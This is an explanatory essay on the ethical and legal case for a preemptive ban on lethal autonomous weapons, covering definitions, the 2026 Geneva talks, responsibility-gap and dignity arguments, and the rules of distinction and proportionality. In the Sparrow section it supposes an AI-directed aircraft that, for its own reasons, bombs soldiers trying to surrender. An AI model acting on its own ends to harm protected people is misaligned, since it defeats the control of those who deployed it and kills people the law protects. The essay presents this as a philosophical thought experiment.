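# Ethical and legal arguments for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons

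## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the proposed ban

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations call one that can kill people a "lethal autonomous weapon", while campaigners and newspapers prefer "killer robot". A coalition of campaign groups has pressed for a treaty against these weapons since 2013, and states have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014. Many advocates want a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibition that states adopt before a weapon is in wide use. States adopted such a ban in 1995, when they prohibited blinding laser weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, cites that ban as proof that early action works in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity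 to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

People support a preemptive ban for different reasons. Some argue that someone must be accountable for deaths in war and that a machine cannot be. Others doubt that machines can obey the laws of war. Still others worry mostly that a ban will come too late, since armies rarely give up a weapon they have come to rely on.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

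Most governments define these weapons by what they do rather than by how sophisticated their software is. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Sari (2026) compares several official definitions, and the verbs "select" and "engage" recur in them.

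US Air Force doctrine gives a way to see what those verbs cover. It divides an attack into six steps:

- Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
- Fix: the attacker establishes what it is and where.
- Track: the attacker keeps following it as it moves.
- Target: the attacker decides whether to strike it, and with what.
- Engage: the weapon fires.
- Assess: the attacker checks the result.

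To count as autonomous, a weapon has to perform the "target" and "engage" steps by itself. In practice it also finds, fixes and tracks the target, because a person who had located a particular vehicle and handed it over to the weapon would already have chosen the target. The weapon is autonomous whether or not a person assesses the result of the strike. People still make many decisions beforehand, such as whether to launch, over what area, for how long and against what kind of object, but they do not decide which individual object or person the weapon hits, or when.

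Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for a person to approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the machine attacks unless a supervisor stops it. The second kind of weapon is autonomous because it attacks if the supervisor does nothing. How much protection the supervisor's veto provides depends on how much time there is to use it.

Remotely piloted drones and software that recommends targets are often confused with autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone has a crew, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, who watch the video and fire the missile. Targeting software sifts surveillance data to find and pinpoint targets and propose strikes, but a person approves each strike. The idea dates back decades. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US air defence network of the late 1950s already generated tracks from radar data and showed operators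 which defences could intercept them. Modern versions are much faster. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, repeats media reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, human approval may be a weak check. Even so, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover such software unless its drafters included it.

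### Borderline cases and present use

In *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, Al Qubaisi (2025) classifies landmines as autonomous weapons because they explode when triggered, without anyone choosing the victim. One could object that a pressure plate does not "select" anything. The question makes little legal difference, because mines have their own treaties.

Ship defence guns are a harder case for anyone who wants to ban the whole category. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount against incoming missiles, can detect and evaluate targets and fire at them in its automatic mode while a sailor supervises. In this mode it functions as an autonomous weapon, but hardly anyone objects to it, because it shoots at missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) surveys the Phalanx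 alongside the Patriot missile defence system, a Russian system that protects tanks, a South Korean sentry gun, and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until a target appears.

Drones with automatic terminal guidance come closer to being autonomous weapons. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has chosen the target, and the machine only tracks and engages it. US policy classes "fire and forget" missiles, which work in much the same way, as semi-autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The same drone would become an autonomous weapon if its software chose its own target from the vehicles in an area, and that change might require only a software update.

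The Group of Governmental Experts, which debates these weapons in Geneva, also had to address this boundary. Its December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), already counted a system as an autonomous weapon even where a human operator sets the target parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on 4 September 2026 that the final wording refers to what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers built it for. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as one formation they have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A system that chooses targets within a class still counts as an autonomous weapon.

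Little is reliably known about the current use of autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people. In November, NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Yet the ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality", and *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, reports their deployment in Ukraine. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the ICRC also counts weapons that attack missiles or vehicles.

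The best-known alleged use of autonomous weapons was in Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported that drones had hunted down retreating fighters, and it described autonomous weapons that could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The disarmament group Article 36 quotes this passage in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The panel did not establish that the weapons had chosen their own targets in that attack. Wreckage seldom shows whether a person approved a strike, so the lack of a confirmed case does not prove that autonomous weapons have never been used.

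### The laws of war in brief

The law on going to war and the law on conduct in war are separate. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force only in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds both sides equally, whoever started it. So a weapon that soldiers could use lawfully might still make governments more likely to start unlawful wars, and an argument about one body of law does not settle questions under the other.

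Four rules of international humanitarian law recur in this debate. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A related rule bans attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm low through their choice of weapon and method, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

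The fourth rule concerns the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some military powers, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the protocol.

### Forms a ban could take

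A total prohibition is the easiest version to state, and it would outlaw every weapon that fits the functional definition. It would end the automatic use of both the Phalanx and the sentry guns. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, which he finds "morally repugnant". But in August 2026, he and the president of the ICRC jointly called for less than a total ban, asking for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

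Another design requires human control over every attack instead of listing forbidden devices, so any weapon that makes such control impossible becomes unlawful. The effect depends on what counts as "control". Requiring a person to approve each target would be nearly the same as a total prohibition. But many existing systems would comply if a commander could exercise control in advance by fixing the area, the duration and the type of target. This ambiguity allows states that oppose a treaty to endorse human control. Russia does so and wants each state to choose its own methods. Turkey accepts the phrase on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control.

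The two-tier approach, proposed by the ICRC, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot foresee and those that target people directly. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. A ship gun that fires at missiles could stay in service within these limits, but a sentry gun that selects and fires on people could not.

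Stop Killer Robots asks for a binding treaty with rules on meaningful human control and a prohibition of anti-personnel systems. Its position differs from the ICRC's mostly in emphasis. The coalition fears that diplomats now treat human control only as an aid to legal compliance, but it thinks control over force matters more broadly. It wants negotiations to last one year and cares less about which forum hosts them. So neither the coalition nor the ICRC, the two best-known advocates of new law, is asking for a total prohibition.

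### The 2026 talks

States conduct these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair says the report characterizes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, and requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance. The report also calls for measures on accountability and for measures to reduce risk, the latter on the basis that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated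 effects.

Consensus required major concessions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The changes also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which excludes the human rights law that governs policing. The text restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but such weapons already could not be used lawfully. According to Stop Killer Robots, the group was not discussing a prohibition of anti-personnel systems.

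The report then went to the CCW Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and the expert group is to report back in 2028. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. A treaty therefore remains possible, but nobody has promised one, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

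Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Other counts measure different things. Stop Killer Robots lists 130 states that favour a binding instrument in principle, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September that supported moving to negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within a year. Austria argued that the technology was moving too fast for more deliberation and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. Panama doubted the value of repeating ten years of discussions. Guterres and the ICRC warned that responsibility for errors and breaches was becoming harder to establish.

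Russia led the resistance: it objected to the agenda on the opening day, kept out observers such as the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week. In September its delegate had said that existing law fully applies, that Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that these weapons have humanitarian advantages.

The United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, and that autonomy used well can reduce the risk to civilians (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). It added that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. That last point would count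 against almost any arms treaty. The US position is at least consistent with its domestic policy, which does not prohibit developing or using these weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

According to EU diplomats cited by Stanciuc, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Turkey had earlier asked for assurances that the report would not hinder legitimate research or force anyone to share source code. India wanted further deliberation, warned against stigmatizing new technology and said that states face different security realities. France and Germany are difficult to place, because NPR listed both among the countries seeking a timetable for binding rules, but at the conference France favoured a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument". According to Bot Mutiny,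 China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol.

Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, attributes the deadlock to several great powers' consistent opposition to new regulation and weaker states' habit of forming coalitions to gain influence. Together, these habits hinder the mutual concessions that a consensus rule should normally produce. The conference roughly fits that pattern, except that the coalition gave way at the end, when Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing.

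Supporters of a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots reads Article 8 of the CCW as allowing a majority of the parties, 65 or more, to have a negotiating conference convened. Of the 76 supporting states that Human Rights Watch counted, 70 are parties. They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as the states behind the 1997 landmine ban did. It is unclear whether all 70 would take either step over the objections of the United States and Russia.

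## Moral arguments: the responsibility gap and human dignity

Better engineering would answer some objections to autonomous weapons. If a weapon mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, its makers can try to fix it. Two moral objections are harder to answer this way. One is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths the weapon causes. The other is that a machine should not decide who dies, however well it performs.

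### Sparrow's argument

The best-known version of the first objection comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has its reasons: perhaps guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants revenge for other robots lost in battle. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Whom should we try here? Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

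1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for each death it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. There is nobody else.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests mainly on respect. Sparrow thinks that killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason for the premise, since nobody can prosecute war crimes without culprits. Sparrow allows for accidents, which happen in every war. A weapon fails his test only if it typically leaves nobody to answer for its victims, and he thinks anti-personnel mines fail it as well.

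Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible, starting with the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their children do after leaving home.

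Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. That works for artillery, because an officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will miss their targets. Sparrow accepts the same reasoning for existing weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

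Sparrow holds that a machine could be morally responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make its target suffer. Docking a robot's wages or scrapping it would count as punishment only if its suffering mattered to us so much that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

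The result is a weapon independent enough to relieve its commander of blame but unable to bear the blame itself. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier. Child soldiers make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet they do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He expects machines to reach this middle stage and finds it hard to imagine them progressing beyond it to full moral responsibility.

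He concludes that using the weapon is unfair either to the victims or to the officer. This is narrower than the claim that nobody is responsible, because an army could rule that the officer always answers. The victims would then have someone to hold to account, but the officer might go to prison for something outside his or her control.

### Does it apply to real weapons?

The machine in the example has something like beliefs and desires, and it revises them. A ship gun that fires at incoming missiles has nothing like them, though it is autonomous by the usual functional definition. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that the argument applies only to a narrow class of machines, those that can choose their own ends but cannot feel pleasure or pain. Sparrow has moved some way towards this view. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he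 suspects that the responsibility argument depends on a richer kind of autonomy than the functional definition requires, and accepts that some of the weapons then being designed would probably have no agency at all.

The responsibility gap argument also has a less demanding version. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015), the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who named the gap, required only that a system adapt to its surroundings in ways nobody can fully predict. Weapons built on machine learning could easily meet that condition. But artillery is unpredictable too, and we still blame the officer who fires it. Anyone who relies on this version has to explain why the officer who launches a drone is different.

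Michael Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, denies that there is a middle zone between a machine that is a moral agent and one that is not. If the machine is not an agent, people are responsible for whatever harm they knew or should have known they were contributing to, and harm that nobody could have foreseen is an ordinary accident. If it is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and we would have to ask whether we may switch it off. Robillard favours the view that it is not an agent. The software is then a set of human decision procedures, morally no different from an office full of clerks who follow the same procedures by hand. Robillard's journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent that a machine could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. *What's So Bad About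 Killer Robots?* (2018) likewise treats the weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers made.

This is probably right about the weapons that states are discussing. It is too hasty as a general claim about agents, since a six-year-old makes decisions without being fully answerable for them. A reader commenting on Robillard's post raises a more practical worry that even if someone is always responsible in principle, the chain of programmers, trainers and officers may be so long that nobody can work out who.

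Simpson and Müller accept that the middle zone exists. They give the example of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-olds abducted and killed in 1993. Nobody was fully responsible for that death, assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted, armed and led into massacres. Someone who hands a learner driver the keys and walks away is negligent even though the learner is partly competent, and so is whoever sends out a half-competent machine. This seems a good reply to Sparrow, whose comparison with child soldiers works only if we ignore the adults who armed them.

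### Ways to close the gap

Simpson and Müller also attack the first premise. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and conditions, which make up its "tolerance level". If it collapses within those limits, the engineer, the inspector or an overloaded lorry's driver is to blame. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is, because making every bridge strong enough to survive one would take money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller would treat weapons the same way. Regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would have to achieve it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved uses. A few deaths might still be nobody's fault. Their illustration is a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

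For an autonomous weapon to be acceptable to non-combatants, Simpson and Müller argue, it must expose them to less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They also consider how risk is distributed, not just the total number of deaths. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 will probably die. A policy that cut the deaths to 11 by nearly eliminating the risk for 19 million people, while making it five times higher for the other million, would be unfair to that million. But a policy that eliminated the risk for half the population and halved it for the rest would make everyone safer, though unequally. They think autonomous weapons could distribute risk in this second way, taking the attacker's soldiers out of danger and making the other side's civilians somewhat safer.

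I̶t is a serious answer, with two weak spots.

The comparison assumes the war would happen anyway, so it fails if these weapons make wars more likely. It also assumes combatants have no complaint about being killed. This leaves out the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, although the same test could cover them.

Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's first premise but propose that someone volunteer to be held responsible. A president or general could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take the blame, or the praise, for whatever the machines do. Ship's captains already accept something similar as part of the job. Because the signer consents, the punishment is no longer unfair to them, and if nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the machines. The proposal is attractive as an incentive, but it is less clear that it makes the signer responsible. A mother who offered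 to serve her son's prison sentence would not become guilty of his crime. The relatives of the dead would also learn who had accepted the blame, but not why the machine acted as it did.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that the commander is already responsible. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen given the order and would not happen without it. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular column, but does control whether there is any risk of a bombing. Himmelreich compares this commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Although the killer does not control which captive dies, nobody would call the killer innocent.

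Because the commander, unlike the killer, may mean well, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous attempt to save a climber. Both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. The argument also covers Sparrow's malicious machine, provided that the commander could have foreseen that it might turn malicious. Controlling the risk seems to be enough for most purposes, even if, as one could object, it amounts to little more than controlling the launch. This control makes the commander answerable for taking the risk, but Himmelreich leaves open when the commander would also be to blame.

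### Whether the law closes it

An officer who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, but criminal responsibility is harder to assign when the weapon does something the officer did not intend. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that this doctrine would seldom make commanders liable for what an autonomous weapon does. A machine cannot form criminal intent, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent, and nobody can punish the machine afterwards. The commander may also have had no warning. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, similarly fears that such weapons could shield commanders from responsibility for what would otherwise have been a war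 crime.

Military rules are stricter than criminal law in this respect. Himmelreich notes that the US Army holds commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, so a commander's career can end even if no one has committed a crime. Legislators could go further and make it an offence to launch an autonomous weapon without good grounds for expecting it to operate within the law. The offence would be the reckless launch itself, so the machine's lack of intentions would not matter.

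State responsibility avoids the problem of intent. A state answers for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, regardless of how the weapon worked internally. Human Rights Watch replies that victims would struggle to collect, because governments and their contractors often have immunity and most people cannot afford a foreign lawsuit. Damages also don't carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction. These objections are valid, but they apply equally to victims of ordinary air strikes. The legal gap looks real but repairable, and the accountability measures that the Geneva expert group called for in September 2026 would address it more directly than a ban would. Someone who doubts that states will ever adopt such measures has a better reason to support a ban.

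### Asaro's argument against delegation

Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Sparrow and two others in 2009, has a different main argument. It would apply even if every death had someone to answer for it:

1. Killing in war is legitimate only if someone has first made an informed and considered judgement that force is justified in that case.
2. Only an accountable human being can make such a judgement.
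3. An autonomous weapon starts an attack without one.
4. So nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an autonomous weapon.

Asaro models his argument on the courtroom, where a defendant has a right to have people consider the evidence, hear rival interpretations and ask whether the rule fits the case. He holds that a computer could not acceptably replace the judge, however well it performed. Armies also delegate authority, from the commander-in-chief down to the private, but at every level they must give it to another responsible person and supervise that person, so a machine cannot take a place in that chain.

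Adding a human is not enough to satisfy the principle. The person needs time, training and adequate information, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who presses a button to approve each name on a scrolling list may be no better than an automaton. Asaro's argument therefore also counts against fast targeting software, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude.

Whether autonomous weapons fail this test depends on what counts as a "case". If it means each person who dies, then artillery fails too, since gunners rarely know whom they will hit. If it means each attack, a defender of autonomous weapons can say that the commander made the considered judgement before launch, by deciding that any tank in a certain valley was a lawful target for the next hour. Asaro could answer that a gunner judges the facts at the moment of firing, whereas a lot can change in the valley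 within the hour. This objection is fair for long missions over busy areas, but much weaker for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for five minutes.

Asaro argues that if software can tell civilians from combatants more reliably than people can, the army should use it to advise soldiers and leave the decision to them. A frightened soldier might still judge worse than a machine, but operating weapons by remote control removes much of that fear without automating any decision to kill.

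Using the machine as an adviser works as long as the person it advises does at least as well as the machine would alone. But people will sometimes overrule good advice, and sometimes there will be no time to give it. Asaro is willing to discuss exemptions for missile defences, where time is shortest. In other cases, he argues that even a measurably better machine should need human review, and he accepts that some people may die as a result. Sparrow expects military competition to lead states to drop that review, which is one reason both want a treaty.

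### Human dignity

Asaro's argument is about the killer's duties, and the dignity argument adds a complaint on behalf of the person killed. Its best-known advocate is the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. An autonomous weapon registers a person only as sensor data that match a target profile, which Heyns thinks reduces the person to an object for destruction. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, quotes him as saying that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Heyns also thinks that the people in whose name the machine kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

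In 2016 Sparrow tried to strengthen the dignity argument by starting from Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, what we do to people must address them as people. A soldier who shoots an enemy combatant, but would not have shot a civilian, recognises something about that person. If a robot does the killing, no such relationship exists.

Sparrow himself raises the best objection, which is that the robot may be only the tool with which an officer kills. In that case the relationship is between the officer and the victims, and it is no more distant than in many accepted forms of killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there, and landmines kill whoever steps on them. The comparison may make us more uneasy about mines and missiles, as Sparrow says, but it hardly distinguishes autonomous weapons from them.

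Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. He argues that most people already see killing by robot as contemptuous in the same way, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to it. He admits that this argument is weaker than opponents of the weapons would like, but thinks it is enough to justify a ban. It does explain the urgency, because if the wrong lies partly in what people take the act to mean, a ban has to come before they get used to it. But they might well get used to it, and this part of the case would then no longer hold.

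Cruel soldiers are a problem for the dignity argument too. A guard who tortures and shoots a prisoner gives him full human attention, and that attention surely makes him worse off. Defenders can reply that the guard might have relented. That possibility matters somewhat in a face-to-face encounter, but very little when the victim is bombed from the air.

The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine would kill fewer civilians. Sparrow answers that soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three, because we expect perfect compliance from people even though we seldom get it. He also isn't persuaded by civilians who say they would prefer the machines, since they are choosing between two threats that the attacker has imposed on them. Both points are sound criticisms of the attacker, but they don't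 settle which weapon an army should use if it is going to attack anyway. The civilians' preference seems like rather good evidence on that question. Someone who still rejects the machine must believe that avoiding the disrespect of killing people by machine is worth some innocent lives, unless Asaro's alternative of a human with a machine adviser turns out to be just as safe.

Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) supports a ban but advises campaigners to use legal and strategic objections too, rather than rely on dignity alone. The word "dignity" has several meanings, including an inherent worth that nobody can lose, social standing and self-respect. Critics also doubt that autonomous weapons pose a special threat to dignity. Sharkey reports the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's view that such a weapon does not in itself humiliate a civilian.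 It may cause dread severe enough to violate dignity, but so may missiles and piloted drones. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do as well.

Renic and Schwarz focus on how organisations kill rather than on the single death. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, which weakens the argument from supporters of autonomous weapons that machines feel no rage or hatred. In the Second Boer War, the British army organised its sweeps for guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by the weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. Such systems sort people into categories, which hides differences that might have saved an individual, and spread responsibility so thinly that participants stop feeling it. Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons intensify both effects, degrading the people who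 use them as well as the targets. They accept that the weapons carry out human instructions, but call this an incomplete description of systems that learn from data and improve through error.

With this addition, the dignity argument applies less easily to artillery and cruise missiles, which do not sort people into categories. The addition also turns a claim of principle into a prediction about how armies will behave, and the historical evidence for that prediction is indirect. The British carried out their sweeps without software, and their commanders wanted the results. The prediction is most convincing for a weapon that searches a town for people who fit a profile, and least convincing for one that targets warships, even though its attacks would also kill sailors.

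## Legal arguments: distinction, proportionality and the Martens Clause

The dignity argument would apply even to a machine that obeyed the laws of war perfectly. Many opponents of autonomous weapons doubt that any machine could, usually citing the rules of distinction and proportionality. Where those rules give no clear answer, opponents appeal to the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty provision about humanity and public conscience.

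### Distinction

The rule of distinction depends on what people are doing, which can change in seconds while their appearance stays the same. Image-recognition software can often tell people with uniforms and rifles from everyone else, but that is not enough to apply the rule. The law protects a soldier who surrenders, even though he is still wearing the uniform. It also protects a soldier too badly wounded to fight, but only if he has stopped fighting, and a man lying still behind a wall may be dying or taking aim.

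Civilians, for their part, lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on this, which is influential but not binding, sets three tests, and an act has to pass all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- Direct causation: the harm would follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
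- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to help one side in the conflict at the other's expense.

A civilian who drives shells to a gun that is firing meets all three tests. The same driver taking shells from a factory to a port does not, because the link to any harm is too indirect. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers looting his shop fails the third test, because he is defending himself rather than joining the war. An overhead camera might record the same truck in the first two cases and only a man with a gun in the last.

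Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that software does not understand context well enough to make such judgements. A machine may misread a tone of voice or a facial expression, and people may behave oddly in front of one, so that their fear looks like a threat. The report makes these points mainly about policing but predicts similar problems in war. It also says machines are unlikely ever to read people as well as people do. Forecasts of that kind have often been wrong, and the argument is easier to defend as a claim about error rates.

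Even low error rates can be too high. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters, and that a weapon's detector catches 95% of fighters but wrongly flags 5% of civilians. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any detector:

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 5% false alarms | 95 | 495 | 84% |
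| Town, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | about 10 | 9% |
| Front line where half the people are fighters, 5% false alarms | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

The odds that a flagged person is a fighter are the odds before the flag, multiplied by the hit rate and divided by the false alarm rate. In the town, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by 19, so it flags 19 fighters for every 99 civilians. We can therefore judge little from a manufacturer's accuracy figure until we know where the army will use the weapon.

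A soldier with the same error rates would do no better on a first look, but could then wait, shout a warning or ask someone. A machine can also look again, but this helps only if its second mistake is independent of its first. It may mistake a farmer with a long tool over his shoulder for a gunman every time.

Under the law, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, read this as barring an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. An 84% chance of hitting a civilian is obviously too high, but it is less clear whether 9% is, because the law sets no number.

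Most of this difficulty disappears if the weapon attacks only air-defence radars, or warships at sea. Few civilians own anything that gives off the same signals, so a target the weapon detects is far more likely to be military, and a radar cannot surrender. Some problems remain, since a ship's crew can surrender and a radar may stand next to a hospital. The distinction argument therefore gives good grounds for prohibiting weapons that target people in towns, but very weak grounds for prohibiting those that target ships.

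### Proportionality

Software can already help with one half of the proportionality rule, estimating civilian harm. US forces estimate civilian casualties with a standard procedure that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that an autonomous weapon could do the same. But the procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer still has to decide whether the expected deaths are excessive compared with the value of destroying the target. The law does not define "excessive", and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

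The military value of a target also changes during a war. A strike on a command post that will probably kill five civilians is easier to justify early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, because destroying the post brings a greater military advantage. Similarly, a tank that is firing on friendly troops is a more valuable target than the same tank far from the front.

Proportionality depends on what the attacker reasonably expected. If a commander expected five civilian deaths and the strike unpredictably caused 15, the attack was still lawful provided that five would not have been excessive. The timing of this judgement therefore matters. A pilot can often revise it until shortly before impact, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make it without knowing exactly where and when the attack will occur.

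Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set a ceiling on civilian harm in advance for each type of target. They think that one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If the situation did not justify even one death, the commander would not launch. A more flexible weapon would let the commander change the ceiling before launch or by radio during the mission. It might also adjust the ceiling on its own under preset rules, for example by raising it when it finds a concentration of tanks. In their view, people would still make the judgement the law requires, but they would make it earlier.

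A limit on civilian deaths for each target doesn't ensure that the total is proportionate, however. Suppose the weapon finds 20 tanks, and destroying the first five stops the enemy's advance. Destroying the other 15 now has much less military value, but the weapon may keep attacking them even if each strike is expected to kill one civilian. The commander could also limit total deaths, or have the weapon report back after destroying five tanks.

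Limits on area, duration and target type make the early judgement more realistic. The area determines who might be nearby, the duration determines how much can change, and the target type roughly determines what the attacker stands to gain. As with Asaro's test, a short attack on tanks in an empty valley would probably pass, but judging a day-long search of a city for armed men would be closer to guesswork. Schmitt and Thurnher accept much of this, as they think a launch becomes harder to justify the longer the weapon runs on old instructions.

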